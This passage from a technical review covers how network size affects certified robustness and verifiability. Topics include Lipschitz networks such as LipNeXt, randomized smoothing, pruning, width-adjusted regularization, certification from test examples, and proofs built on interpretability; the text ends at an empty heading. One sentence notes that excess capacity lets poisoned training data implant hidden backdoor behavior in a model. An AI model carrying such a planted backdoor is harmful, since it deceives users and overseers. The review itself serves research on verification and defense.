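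LipNeXt also does without convolutions. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson prove that a convolution that treats each channel separately, and wraps around at the edges of the image, preserves all distances only if it has a single nonzero weight, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution just shifts the image, perhaps with its sign reversed. Each block of the network therefore works as follows, where the channels are the numbers stored at each position in the image:

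1. Add a learned number to each position, so that later layers can tell positions apart.
2. Mix the channels with an orthogonal matrix.
3. Shift a quarter of the channels by one position, a sixteenth in each of four directions.
4. Undo the mixing from step 2, mix the channels with another orthogonal matrix, and add biases.
5. Replace three quarters of the channels with their absolute values.

No step can move two inputs farther apart, so the network's Lipschitz constant is at most 1. Because only the last step can bring them closer together, this bound loosens little from layer to layer.

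The simpler operations also run well at low numerical precision. On the same hardware, a LipNeXt network with one billion parameters took 8.9 minutes per pass through ImageNet, while BRONet, a 2025 Lipschitz network with 86 million parameters, took 10.5 minutes.

Hu, Hu and Fredrikson tested the effect of network size using 400 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. They kept the depth at 32 blocks, varied the width, and certified at an ℓ₂ radius of 1. The last two columns are calculated from their results.

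| Width | Parameters | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Gap, in points | Certified share of correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 64 million | 40.5% | 22.9% | 17.6 | 57% |
| 1,456 | about 130 million | 43.5% | 24.5% | 19.0 | 56% |
| 2,048 | 256 million | 45.8% | 26.2% | 19.6 | 57% |
| 2,896 | 512 million | 48.5% | 28.2% | 20.3 | 58% |
| 4,096 | 1 billion | 51.7% | 30.0% | 21.7 | 58% |

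Each doubling of the number of parameters added, on average, 2.8 points to clean accuracy and 1.8 to certified accuracy, and neither shows signs of leveling off. This is the clearest evidence so far that making a network larger can improve both its accuracy and its verifiability.

But the gap between the two accuracies widened by about four points, and the share of correct answers that came with a proof barely changed. Even a constant share is some progress, since the images that only the larger networks classify correctly are probably harder. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson didn't attack these networks, so their results don't show whether the uncertified images are fragile. They also didn't train ordinary networks of the same sizes, which would be needed to tell whether the gap to ordinary networks is shrinking.

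Making LipNeXt deeper helped up to a point. At a width of 2,048, certified accuracy rose from 24.7% with 16 blocks to 26.9% with 64, but was 26.8% with 128. With the total fixed at one billion parameters, 32 blocks worked best, and the extremes of 8 and 128 blocks scored only one to two points lower on each measure. LipNeXt evidently tolerates much more depth than interval-trained networks do.

On all 1,000 ImageNet classes, the researchers trained separate networks for two radii. Each result gives clean accuracy, then certified accuracy. A dash means they reported no figure.

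| Network | Parameters | Synthetic training images | Radius 36/255 | Radius 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | no | 45.6% / 35.0% | 18.8% / 14.2% |
| BRONet | 86 million | no | 49.3% / 37.6% | – |
| BRONet | 86 million | yes | 52.3% / 40.7% | – |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | no | 55.9% / 40.3% | 40.2% / 21.1% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | no | 57.0% / 41.2% | 41.0% / 22.4% |

At a radius of 1, the largest LipNeXt network has more than twice LiResNet's clean accuracy, and its certified accuracy is 8.2 points higher. Going from one to two billion parameters added only about one point to each measure.

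At the smaller radius, extra training data raised certified accuracy almost as much as extra size did. BRONet, trained partly on synthetic images, came within half a percentage point of a LipNeXt network with 23 times as many parameters. LipNeXt led mainly in clean accuracy, by 4.7 points. LipNeXt might improve further with synthetic images, which Hu, Hu and Fredrikson didn't use on ImageNet.

### Extra capacity needs extra data

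CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, and larger networks don't always do better on it. The table shows LipNeXt's results at three ℓ₂ radii.

| Parameters | Synthetic images | Clean accuracy | Certified, 36/255 | Certified, 72/255 | Certified, 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 million | no | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| 256 million | no | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| 256 million | yes | 88.2% | 79.2% | 68.0% | 54.9% |
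| 512 million | yes | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

Without synthetic images, quadrupling the parameters raised clean accuracy and certified accuracy at the smallest radius, but lowered certified accuracy at the largest radius by 2.6 points. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson attribute such losses to robust overfitting, in which a network keeps becoming more robust on its training images while becoming less robust on new ones. They don't report certified accuracy on the training images, which would show whether this happened. The larger network may instead have settled at a different balance, with more clean accuracy and less robustness to large changes.

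Training with synthetic images removed the loss. The images came from a diffusion model (an image generator that learns to turn noise into pictures) trained on the CIFAR-10 training images. With them, the 256-million-parameter network's certified accuracy at the largest radius rose by 11.6 points, and doubling the network's size then improved every measure. Hu and colleagues, who made the images, discarded the least convincing fifth using a classifier pretrained on 940 million other images, so the synthetic set also depends on data from outside CIFAR-10.

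The extra data contributed more than the extra parameters. With synthetic images, a BRONet network of 68 million parameters reached 87.2% clean accuracy and 54.5% certified accuracy at the largest radius. The LipNeXt network, with 256 million parameters, improved clean accuracy by only 1.0 point and certified accuracy by only 0.4 points.

Altstidl, Dobre and colleagues (2023), in *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models*, varied model size and training data together for two older Lipschitz designs, LOT and GloroNet. The results below are for CIFAR-10 at 36/255 after their longest training runs, with clean accuracy first.

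| Design | Synthetic images | Smallest network | Largest network | Gain in certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOT | none | 76.75% / 63.81% | 76.62% / 64.39% | 0.6 |
| LOT | 5 million | 80.56% / 68.00% | 81.42% / 69.05% | 1.1 |
| GloroNet | none | 77.56% / 64.14% | 79.33% / 65.21% | 1.1 |
| GloroNet | 5 million | 78.34% / 66.34% | 80.28% / 68.12% | 1.8 |

Synthetic images nearly doubled the benefit of a larger network for both designs, but adding them to the smallest network raised certified accuracy more than switching to the largest network did.

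Researchers disagree about why synthetic images help. Altstidl and colleagues found that networks with a large gap between training and test accuracy gained the most, which suggests that the images reduce overfitting. Hu and colleagues argue that Lipschitz networks, which tend to underfit, use much of their capacity on unusual or ambiguous images. Generated images are easier on average, so mixing them in leaves more capacity for typical cases. In their experiments, certified accuracy at 36/255 was 69.2% with real images only, 75.4% with generated images only, and 78.1% with three generated images for each real one.

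An experiment with SortNet, the Lipschitz network that did best at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, supports the overfitting explanation. Dropout limits how freely a network can use its capacity. When Altstidl and colleagues removed it, SortNet's best certified accuracy fell from 39.7% to 37.4% with real images only, but rose from 41.3% to 41.8% with synthetic images as well. The extra usable capacity reduced accuracy until there was enough data to use it well. The 41.8% also exceeds SortNet's original 40.39%, so extra data can slightly improve the best certified accuracy at this radius.

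LipNeXt's best CIFAR-10 result can be roughly compared with those of the interval-trained networks. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so changing each by at most ε changes the image by at most √3072 · ε, or about 55ε, in the ℓ₂ norm. An ℓ₂ guarantee at 108/255 therefore covers every ℓ∞ change of up to about 1.95/255. The largest LipNeXt network has this guarantee on 55.8% of test images, with 92.7% clean accuracy. At an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255, AD-CERT certified 65.08% of images, with 79.21% clean accuracy.

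LipNeXt's clean accuracy is higher even than the ordinary CNN7's 91.27%, so a provable network can recover the clean accuracy that a CNN7 usually loses in certified training. But LipNeXt had the advantage of far more parameters and the synthetic images, and an ordinary network with both would probably be more accurate still. The share of images LipNeXt certified was also about nine percentage points lower than AD-CERT's. However, its ℓ₂ guarantee covers many changes besides the ℓ∞ ones, so it may be robust at 2/255 on more images than it certified.

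### Randomized smoothing of large pretrained models

Randomized smoothing can give guarantees for a network of any size and design, because it doesn't analyze the network's layers at all. Cohen and colleagues published the standard version in 2019. It replaces the network's single answer with a vote:

1. Make many copies of the image, and add normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel of each copy.
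2. Classify each noisy copy with the original network.
3. Return the most common answer.

Let p be the probability that the network gives the winning answer on a noisy copy, and let Φ be the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If an attacker changes the image by r in the ℓ₂ norm, the probability of that answer can't fall below Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ). This stays above one half, so the vote can't change, as long as

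r < σ Φ⁻¹(p).

For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, the vote is robust to any change smaller than 1.16.

The guarantee is probabilistic because p can only be estimated from a sample. If all n noisy copies receive the same answer and we accept a 0.1% risk of error, the estimate for p is 0.001^(1/n). The maximum radius is then about 2.5σ for 1,000 copies and 3.8σ for 100,000, so a hundred times the computation raises it by only about half. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson note that certifying one image takes thousands to tens of thousands of runs of the network, so most studies test at most 1,000 images. A Lipschitz certificate takes one run and has no sampling error.

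Ordinary classifiers do badly on noisy images, so smoothing usually requires training the classifier on noise. As *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) explains, Salman and colleagues avoided this in 2020 by removing the noise before classification, which made it possible to use pretrained classifiers. In 2022 Carlini and colleagues used an existing diffusion model to remove the noise, so that neither part needed new training. *Beyond Classification* (2025) describes how the parts fit together. A diffusion model is trained at many noise levels, each defined by a number α, and the method uses the level for which

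σ² = (1 − α)/α.

The diffusion model cleans the noisy image, and the pretrained classifier labels the result. Carlini and colleagues clean each image in a single step, which is much faster than running all the usual steps.

This combination certifies more images than the best Lipschitz networks. According to Hu and colleagues, the method of Carlini and colleagues certified 79.3% of CIFAR-10 images at an ℓ₂ radius of 0.25 and 65.5% at 0.5, with 91.2% clean accuracy. The largest LipNeXt network has similar clean accuracy but certified 55.8% at a radius of 0.42 (108/255), about ten points less than smoothing certified at the larger radius of 0.5.

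With smoothing, adding more noise still gives larger certified radii but lowers clean accuracy, because the noise hides more of the image. At a radius of 1, Carlini and colleagues' method certified 35.5% of images, and its clean accuracy fell to 81.5%. Hu and colleagues' Lipschitz network certified 35.1% at that radius but had a lower clean accuracy of 68.1%.

A more accurate classifier doesn't remove the trade-off. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) reports experiments on 250 ImageNet images with a large pretrained classifier. This classifier is 88.6% accurate on ordinary images, more than 31 points above the largest LipNeXt network. Cleaning and classifying each noisy copy five times and taking a vote, instead of doing it once, raised certified accuracy but lowered clean accuracy for two methods that remove the noise over several steps.

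With smoothing, a large network's ability to generalize can carry over to a system with guarantees, but the guarantee applies only to the vote, and the underlying network remains as hard to verify as before. Smoothing also works better for some norms than others. When Altstidl and colleagues reviewed the field in 2023, smoothing had not achieved considerable robustness in the ℓ∞ norm, which is used for most of the networks trained with IBP.

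## When does extra capacity make verification harder?

Extra capacity makes verification harder when training does nothing to control it. If the training penalty stays the same, widening a network raises its clean accuracy but also lets attacks change its answers more often. Deleting most of a network's convolutional weights can raise the share of images that a verifier can certify from about 2% to 30% or 40%. When engineers rely on tests instead of proofs, one spare gate can hide an error that only testing every possible input is sure to find.

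### What spare neurons cost a verifier

A verifier has to bound every neuron, including those that contribute nothing to accuracy. If doubling a network's width also doubles the number of unstable neurons from 100 to 200, the maximum number of cases to check rises from 2¹⁰⁰ to 2²⁰⁰. *Clip-and-Verify* (2025) extends this count to activation functions with K linear pieces, where each additional unstable neuron multiplies that maximum by K.

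Spare neurons can also loosen the bounds without changing the output, as in the two-neuron network with weights (10, −9), and the ordinary loss does not penalize such cancellation. Wider networks also have looser IBP bounds at random initial weights.

A proof must also cover inputs that played no part in training. Within the allowed region around an image, a ReLU network consists of linear pieces, one for each on-off combination of neurons that occurs there. With two inputs, a layer of 10 neurons can create up to 56 pieces and a layer of 20 up to 211, and the number grows faster with more inputs. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) proves that, in the worst case, essentially no method's running time scales better with input dimension than that of brute-force enumeration. The paper suggests avoiding this by using networks with few linear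 pieces or training that guarantees efficient verification.

Verifiers can avoid some of the extra work by simplifying the network. They can leave out any neuron that stays off throughout the input region without changing any output there, and *Fast SDP certification of neural networks* (2026) notes that more than half of the neurons in common vision networks can be inactive. In *Fully Automatic Neural Network Reduction for Formal Verification*, Ladner and Althoff (2023) also merge neurons whose outputs barely vary over the region, replacing them with a constant and adding the possible error to the next layer as an interval. A proof for the smaller network therefore also holds for the original.

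On MNIST networks with two to six hidden layers of 256 neurons, only 5% to 15% of the neurons remained on average after merging, and the method still verified all 100 sampled images, but the radius was only 0.01. On a different network with six layers of 200 ReLUs, the share that remained rose from 29% at a radius of 0.001 to 56% at 0.005. Fewer neurons are nearly constant over a larger region, so merging helps less at larger radii, where verification is already harder.

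A verifier could also work on a pruned copy of the network, with some weights removed. If no score in the copy differs from the original's by more than τ anywhere in the region, the margins differ by at most 2τ. *Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verifications of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers* (2026) proves that the original is then robust if the copy's margin stays above 2τ. But this method requires first proving the limit τ, which requires bounding the original network over the whole region.

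### Wider networks need a stronger penalty

Width can also reduce robustness itself. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?*, trained networks of different widths against attacks on CIFAR-10. They used TRADES, a 2019 method whose loss is roughly

L = L_clean + λ (L_attack − L_clean),

where λ sets how heavily training penalizes the increase in loss under attack.

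They measured clean accuracy, robust accuracy and perturbation stability, which is the share of images on which no allowed perturbation changes the network's answer, correct or not. The table gives results at a perturbation radius of 8/255 for a 34-layer network at its base width and at 5 and 10 times that width. The last three rows use the λ that gave each width its highest accuracy under attack.

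| Width | λ | Clean accuracy | Stability under attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 76.26% | 69.33% | 47.81% |
| 5 | 6 | 84.44% | 68.27% | 54.45% |
| 10 | 6 | 84.90% | 67.25% | 54.18% |
| 1 | 9 | 73.78% | 71.92% | 48.01% |
| 5 | 12 | 81.59% | 72.00% | 55.61% |
| 10 | 18 | 82.21% | 72.04% | 56.43% |

With the penalty strength λ fixed at 6, stability fell as width increased, and the widest network was no more robust than the middle one. Researchers had commonly tuned λ on small networks and reused it on large ones, which made width look less useful than it is. With λ retuned, all three widths had a stability of about 72%, and the widest network had 8.4 points more clean accuracy than the narrowest. The extra capacity helped only with a penalty three times as strong, and most of the benefit came from the first increase in width.

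To explain the loss of stability, Wu and colleagues prove that the slope of the loss near an input is at most of order √m in a network of width m. The proof assumes very small perturbations and weights that barely change during training. They also measured larger slopes in the wider networks, which the proof alone doesn't establish because it gives only an upper limit.

Their remedy, width adjusted regularization, sets λ automatically:

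1. Tune λ on a thin network, and record the ratio of the clean loss to the extra loss under attack at the end of training.
2. While training the wide network, raise λ whenever this ratio falls below the recorded value, and lower λ whenever it rises above.

The method set λ to 16.43 for the widest network, which reached 56.46% accuracy under attack. This took 50 GPU hours, including tuning the thin network, whereas trying six values of λ on the wide network took 192. Against a stronger set of attacks, the network's accuracy was 54.73%, compared with 53.08% for the original TRADES network of the same size.

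These experiments didn't include a verifier, but certified training has similar settings. Comparisons that change a network's width without retuning those settings could also understate the benefit of width.

Retuning may not always be enough. *The curse of overparametrization in adversarial training* (2022) derives an exact formula for robust error in very large two-layer models whose first-layer weights stay random. It finds that high over-parameterization can hurt robustness on new data, even with adversarial training. Such models can't learn new features, so the result may not apply to networks that train every layer. But robust overfitting can have a similar effect in those networks when data are scarce.

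### Pruning can expose hidden robustness

If spare capacity makes proofs harder, removing it should make them easier. Li, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Can Pruning Improve Certified Robustness of Neural Networks?*, tested this on a seven-layer convolutional network. Their basic method was iterative magnitude pruning:

1. Train the network, then remove the 20% of the remaining convolutional weights that are closest to zero.
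2. Reset all other weights to their values from before training.
3. Train again, and repeat up to 16 times, after which about 3% of the convolutional weights remain.

The table compares the full networks with the best pruned ones. Certification used β-CROWN, an earlier version of α,β-CROWN, on 200 test images, with a radius of 0.1 for FashionMNIST and 2/255 for SVHN and CIFAR-10. A dash means the paper gives no figure.

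| Dataset | Training | Convolutional weights kept | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | Against attacks | 100% | 85.2% | 81.2% | 1.5% |
| FashionMNIST | Against attacks | 3% | 80.2% | 75.3% | 39.0% |
| SVHN | Against attacks | 100% | 94.8% | 89.2% | 2.0% |
| SVHN | Against attacks | 3% | 92.3% | 84.4% | 31.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Against attacks | 100% | 82.4% | 68.6% | 1.5% |
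| CIFAR-10 | Against attacks | 3% | 62.2% | 55.4% | 23.5% |
| FashionMNIST | Certified | 100% | 77.2% | – | 68.8% |
| FashionMNIST | Certified | 7% | 78.1% | – | 73.5% |
| SVHN | Certified | 100% | 76.3% | – | 62.0% |
| SVHN | Certified | 16% | 82.0% | – | 67.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | Certified | 100% | 54.1% | – | 43.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Certified | 13% | 61.0% | – | 50.1% |

The attack-trained networks are the strongest evidence that spare capacity obstructs proofs. Pruning made them slightly to moderately less robust under attack, but the verifier could prove robustness for far more inputs. As a share of accuracy under attack, certified accuracy rose from about 2% to between 37% and 52%. The share of unstable neurons generally fell as pruning continued. Clean accuracy fell by 2.5 points on SVHN and 20 points on CIFAR-10.

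With certified training, pruning improved both clean and certified accuracy. Adding NRSLoss, a penalty on unstable neurons, raised the CIFAR-10 result further, to 62.2% clean and 51.2% certified accuracy, while keeping 21% of the convolutional weights. The penalty is weaker for neurons in channels that matter more to the network. The gains were smaller at a radius of 8/255, where pruning alone raised certified accuracy by 0.5 points and pruning with NRSLoss raised it by 2.2 points.

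The gains from pruning certified networks may be partly due to the weakness of the unpruned network. On CIFAR-10, it had only 54.1% clean accuracy, while Kaulen and colleagues' best CROWN-IBP network, also unpruned and trained with a closely related method, reached 76.78%. Li and colleagues say they had to use a small network because larger ones didn't fit in the verifier's memory, and they attribute better published results to larger networks. They also chose the best of up to 16 pruning levels using the same 200 images on which they report results, which favors the pruned networks.

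*Compression Aware Certified Training* (Xu and Singh, 2025) later applied NRSLoss pruning to a stronger network, a CNN7 trained with SABR. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, removing 70% of the weights raised certified accuracy from 61.26% to 61.88% and clean accuracy from 75.27% to 76.25%. These gains are much smaller than those for the earlier, weaker networks.

Their method, CACTUS, prepares a network for pruning during training. For each batch of images, it computes the loss of the full network and of a copy with 25%, 50% or 75% of its weights removed, then updates the shared weights to reduce both. The next table compares CACTUS with ordinary SABR training on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then certified accuracy, both measured without retraining after pruning.

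| Weights removed | SABR | CACTUS |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.21% / 62.83% | 78.29% / 61.90% |
| 50% | 78.14% / 58.08% | 79.13% / 63.16% |
| 70% | 73.31% / 57.27% | 79.30% / 64.74% |
| 90% | 45.32% / 32.45% | 48.67% / 35.23% |
| 99% | 24.56% / 15.67% | 28.34% / 18.45% |

Pruning can remove 70% of a CACTUS network's weights without reducing its clean or certified accuracy. Beyond that, both collapse. Pruning also does not beat careful tuning, since the tuned, unpruned SABR network of Kaulen and colleagues had 2.7 points more clean accuracy than the best CACTUS network and almost the same certified accuracy.

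Xu and Singh also tested quantization, which keeps every weight but stores it less precisely. Storing the SABR network's weights as 8-bit integers lowered its certified accuracy from 62.83% to 17.86%. With a version of CACTUS that trains against small changes to the weights, certified accuracy fell only from 60.73% to 58.33%. A compressed copy therefore needs its own proof, because the proof for the full-precision network may not hold for it.

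### Does pruning refute the argument for capacity?

Pruning shows that a verifiable network doesn't need all the weights it had during training, but it may have needed them to reach a good solution. The lottery ticket hypothesis, which Frankle and Carbin proposed in 2018, holds that a large network contains small subnetworks that can match its accuracy when trained alone from the same initial weights. A larger network contains more of these candidate subnetworks, and training it helps to identify a good one.

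Li and colleagues' experiments fit this explanation. With certified training, every pruning method except random pruning found subnetworks that matched or beat the full network on both clean and certified accuracy at 2/255. Random pruning gave very poor clean accuracy, so it matters which weights remain, and the researchers learned which to keep by training the larger network first. Retraining the remaining weights from their initial values also worked better than continuing from their final values.

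Even the pruned networks had excess capacity. The researchers removed only convolutional weights, and judging by the layer sizes, the fully connected layers held another 206,000. The CIFAR-10 network that kept 13% of its convolutional weights therefore had about 266,000 weights in total, which is 40% of the original number and more than five per training image.

So pruning is compatible with the claim that width helps certified training converge. It is less consistent with the idea that the finished network must be very large, because only the remaining weights count as parameters in the law of robustness. But that law concerns networks that fit noisy training data closely, and a certified network with 61% clean accuracy probably doesn't. Neither Li and colleagues nor Xu and Singh compared their pruned networks with networks trained at the smaller size from the start, so their results can't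 show how much the extra capacity helped.

Easier certification doesn't guarantee a useful network, either. *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness* (2025) proves that pruning alone can only improve a certified robustness bound for networks that control simulated robots. But a network with no weights left is useless even though it is perfectly robust, because it gives the same output for every input. In the experiments, one robot kept its performance until about 70% of the weights were removed, while another's robustness collapsed beyond 50%.

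### One extra gate can defeat testing

Extra capacity hinders verification much more when engineers can check only a network's answers and not its weights. In *Certification from Examples is Hard for Circuits and Transformers under Minimal Overparametrization*, Back de Luca and Fountoulakis (2026) ask how many correct answers are enough to show that a trained system computes exactly the intended function. A certificate here is a set of test inputs such that any system of the allowed size that answers all of them correctly must be correct on every input.

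Their main theorem concerns threshold circuits, which resemble neural networks whose neurons output only 0 or 1. Each gate outputs 1 if a weighted sum of its inputs reaches a threshold. For any function of n binary inputs that a circuit with s gates and a depth of at least two can compute, a certificate must include all 2ⁿ possible inputs if circuits with one more gate at the same depth are allowed.

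The proof constructs a faulty circuit for every input:

1. Choose an input pattern, such as 101.
2. Add a gate that outputs 1 only for this pattern. For 101, it checks whether x₁ − x₂ + x₃ ≥ 2.
3. Connect this gate to the output gate with a positive or negative weight large enough to outweigh everything else, so that it reverses the answer for this pattern.
4. The new circuit is wrong on 101 and right on every other input, so only a test of 101 can expose it. The same construction works for each of the 2ⁿ patterns, so the certificate must include them all.

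One extra gate can make an easy function hard to certify. One function in the paper outputs 1 if exactly one of its n input bits is 1 or if all of them are. Two gates can compute it, and among two-gate circuits the smallest certificate has n(n − 1)/2 + 2n + 2 inputs, which is 232 for n = 20. With a third gate allowed, the certificate needs all 1,048,576 inputs. A similar theorem holds for transformers with one extra attention head and six extra numbers at each position.

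Tolerating a few errors barely helps, because the certificate still grows exponentially if the number of allowed mistakes grows only as a fixed power of n. Allowing mistakes on a fixed share of inputs, such as 1%, makes a much smaller certificate possible, but 1% of 2ⁿ inputs is still an exponentially large number.

Back de Luca and Fountoulakis also looked for such errors in transformers trained to check binary addition. Each transformer received two n-bit numbers and a proposed sum, and had to accept only the correct sum. They trained 150 transformers for each of three values of n, teaching them the intermediate sums and carries as well. They kept a transformer only after it made no errors on two fixed checks. Each check used up to 20,000 pairs of numbers and included, for each pair, the correct sum and every version of it with one wrong bit. They then tested the transformers on pairs held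 out from training.

| Bits per number | Test examples | Transformers with errors | Median errors among those |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 163,840 | 1 of 150 | 2 |
| 10 | 3,145,728 | 10 of 150 | 5 |
| 12 | 58,720,256 | 44 of 150 | 15.5 |

Most of the faulty transformers failed on different examples. With 10-bit numbers, no two of the ten shared an error, so exposing them all took at least ten examples, and ten were enough only if the tester already knew where the errors were. Random sampling would need 3,010,601 examples, about 96% of the test set, for a 95% chance of exposing all ten, largely because one transformer made only a single error. Testing only the correct sums and those with a wrong bit in one of the top three positions covered 90% of the known errors with a third of the examples.

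These errors arose by accident, but excess capacity also lets poisoned training data implant hidden behavior in a model, according to *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (2021).

All the transformers in the experiment had about 205,000 parameters, so it doesn't show that extra capacity caused the errors. The theorem covers every circuit of the allowed size, including many that training might never produce. In the construction, the extra gate has more influence on the output than all the other connections together, and a penalty on large weights would discourage this. Back de Luca and Fountoulakis leave open whether the biases of training make certification easier in practice.

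The theorem also does not limit verifiers that read the weights. Almost every test will miss a gate that responds to a single input, but a verifier could find the faulty input from the gate's weights. As a network's capacity grows, a finite set of tests can establish less about it, and a guarantee has to depend more on analyzing the network itself.

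## Does the conflict also arise for other kinds of guarantee?

Similar conflicts arise for guarantees about things other than small changes to images, but extra capacity affects them differently. Short proofs that a model is accurate over all its inputs are weak when its weights follow no known pattern. In transformers trained to have mostly zero weights, increasing the total number of weights makes the models both more capable and easier to understand. Exact guarantees against corrupted training labels are possible for very wide networks, because these networks behave like a much simpler kind of model.

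### Proving accuracy over all inputs

Certified accuracy counts test images, so it doesn't directly cover any others. For a very small task, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) proved lower bounds on accuracy over all possible inputs in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained 151 transformers, each from different random weights, to find the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each transformer has a single attention head and, going by its layer sizes, about 8,300 parameters. On average, the transformers answer 99.92% of the 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs correctly.

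To shorten the proofs, the researchers first worked out from the weights how the transformers solve the task, an approach called mechanistic interpretability. The attention head gives each of the four numbers a score and converts the scores into shares that add up to one. Each number then influences the output in proportion to its share, mainly by making itself a more likely answer. Raising a number by one multiplies its share relative to the others by about 3.4, so the model usually outputs the largest number.

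The proofs use this explanation to different degrees:

1. The brute-force proof ignores it and runs the transformer on every input.
2. The three-number proof checks only inputs made up of the largest number, the last number and at most one other. If the transformer is right on these, the averaging in the attention head guarantees that it is right on mixtures of them too.
3. Shorter proofs avoid checking every combination of three numbers. When the smaller numbers are well below the largest, these proofs assume the worst about how they affect the output.
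4. The shortest proofs also replace the matrices behind the attention scores with simple approximations, and add a worst-case allowance for the error.

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Three numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Worst case over smaller numbers | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Approximate attention scores | 2 million | 31.6% |

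The three-number proof takes about four million times less computation than brute force, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. It also works for longer inputs. For a model that finds the largest of 20 numbers, brute force would take about 2⁷⁰ times as much computation as training GPT-3, while the three-number proof guaranteed 88.4% accuracy in under two minutes.

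Every row of the table uses the same transformers, so their actual accuracy is the same throughout, and the shorter proofs establish less of it. Nobody trained these transformers to make their accuracy easier to prove, so the results don't show how much such training would reduce accuracy.

### Why unexplained weights weaken short proofs

The attention scores come from multiplying four matrices. A simple pattern accounts for most of each matrix, and what remains looks like random noise. For one transformer, Gross and colleagues compared several limits on how much this noise could change the difference between two numbers' scores:

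| Method | Largest possible change |
|---|---|
| Multiply the four noise matrices and measure the result | 1.85 |
| Multiply the most that each matrix can stretch a vector | 43 |
| Assume the worst case through each matrix in turn | 97 |
| Multiply the overall sizes of the matrices | 2,732 |

On the same scale, raising a number by one raises its score by about 7, so the actual noise is too small to reverse the order of any two numbers. But a proof that has to allow for a change of 97 can't rule out that a number gets more attention than another about 14 higher.

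The noise matrices rarely combine in the worst way, but a proof can't assume this without either multiplying them or showing why it holds. Multiplying the Lipschitz constants of a network's layers overestimates the network's steepness for much the same reason. A proof that multiplied some of the attention matrices together guaranteed 67.5% accuracy on average, compared with 31.6% for one that multiplied none. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up across layers.

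Extra capacity probably makes this worse if it adds weights without a pattern, although the experiments didn't vary the width of the transformers. In those experiments, transformers with nearly the same accuracy tended to have tighter bounds when their attention scores followed the simple pattern more closely, even when the proofs were the same length. Reading the weights avoids the problem Back de Luca and Fountoulakis found with testing, where one spare gate can force a tester to try every input.

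If the neurons do follow a pattern, width may help. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) studies transformers trained to add numbers that wrap around, like hours on a clock. It found that each neuron in the ReLU layer computes the area of one rectangle under a curve, so the layer approximates an integral. A proof can then reason about the integral instead of each neuron separately. Adding neurons should make the rectangles narrower and the approximation error smaller.

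Both projects required people to write proofs for a particular model and task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines how to automate this with a crosscoder, a separate network that describes a model's activity at many layers as a combination of shared features. The proof follows the error in this description from layer to layer:

ε_l ≤ K_l ε_{l−1} + e_l,

where ε_l is the limit on the error after layer l, K_l is the layer's Lipschitz constant and e_l is the new error that arises there. If K_l were 2 in each of ten layers, an error present before the first would grow about a thousandfold. For a whole language model, the resulting bounds are too loose to guarantee anything, though they are informative within a single layer.

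Much of the new error arises when several features affect the same neuron. The paper therefore adds a penalty that encourages one feature to dominate at each neuron. In a language model with 33 million parameters, this raised the dominant feature's average share from 30% to 60%, and the crosscoder still reproduced the model's activity almost as well as before. Raising the share further made the reproduction less accurate. This trade-off looked much the same across a roughly thousandfold range of model sizes, so larger models were neither easier nor harder to describe in this way.

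### Making transformers sparse enough to understand

If unexplained weights are the problem, one remedy is to train models with fewer weights to explain. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, did this at OpenAI with small transformers trained on Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. They started with dense matrices and gradually zeroed more of the weights over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand is nonzero.

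To measure how easy a model is to understand, the researchers wrote 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether a string should end with a single or a double quotation mark. They looked for the smallest part of the model, or circuit, that could do each task:

1. Train a set of switches that turn individual neurons and channels on or off. A component that is off keeps its average value from the training data.
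2. Adjust the switches to keep as few components as possible while the task loss stays at 0.15, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 86% for the right answer.
3. Count the nonzero weights that connect the remaining components.

A model's circuit size is the average of these counts over the 20 tasks. Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models that predicted code equally well. The quotation-mark circuit has only nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark and another distinguishes single from double. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string.

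Making a model sparser without changing its total size made its circuits smaller but its predictions worse. Making it wider with the same number of nonzero weights improved both circuit size and predictions. This is direct evidence that extra capacity can ease a conflict of this kind. The added capacity consists only of more positions where a nonzero weight could go. Doubling the number of positions adds about one bit of choice per nonzero weight and leaves each neuron with fewer connections. The success of pruning in certified networks fits the same explanation.

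Gao and colleagues have been unable to preserve this advantage beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. The sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, because today's chips handle scattered nonzero weights poorly. The researchers think such models are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones, so they also trained sparse models to imitate dense ones layer by layer. The results are promising but preliminary.

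### Why a readable circuit isn't a proof

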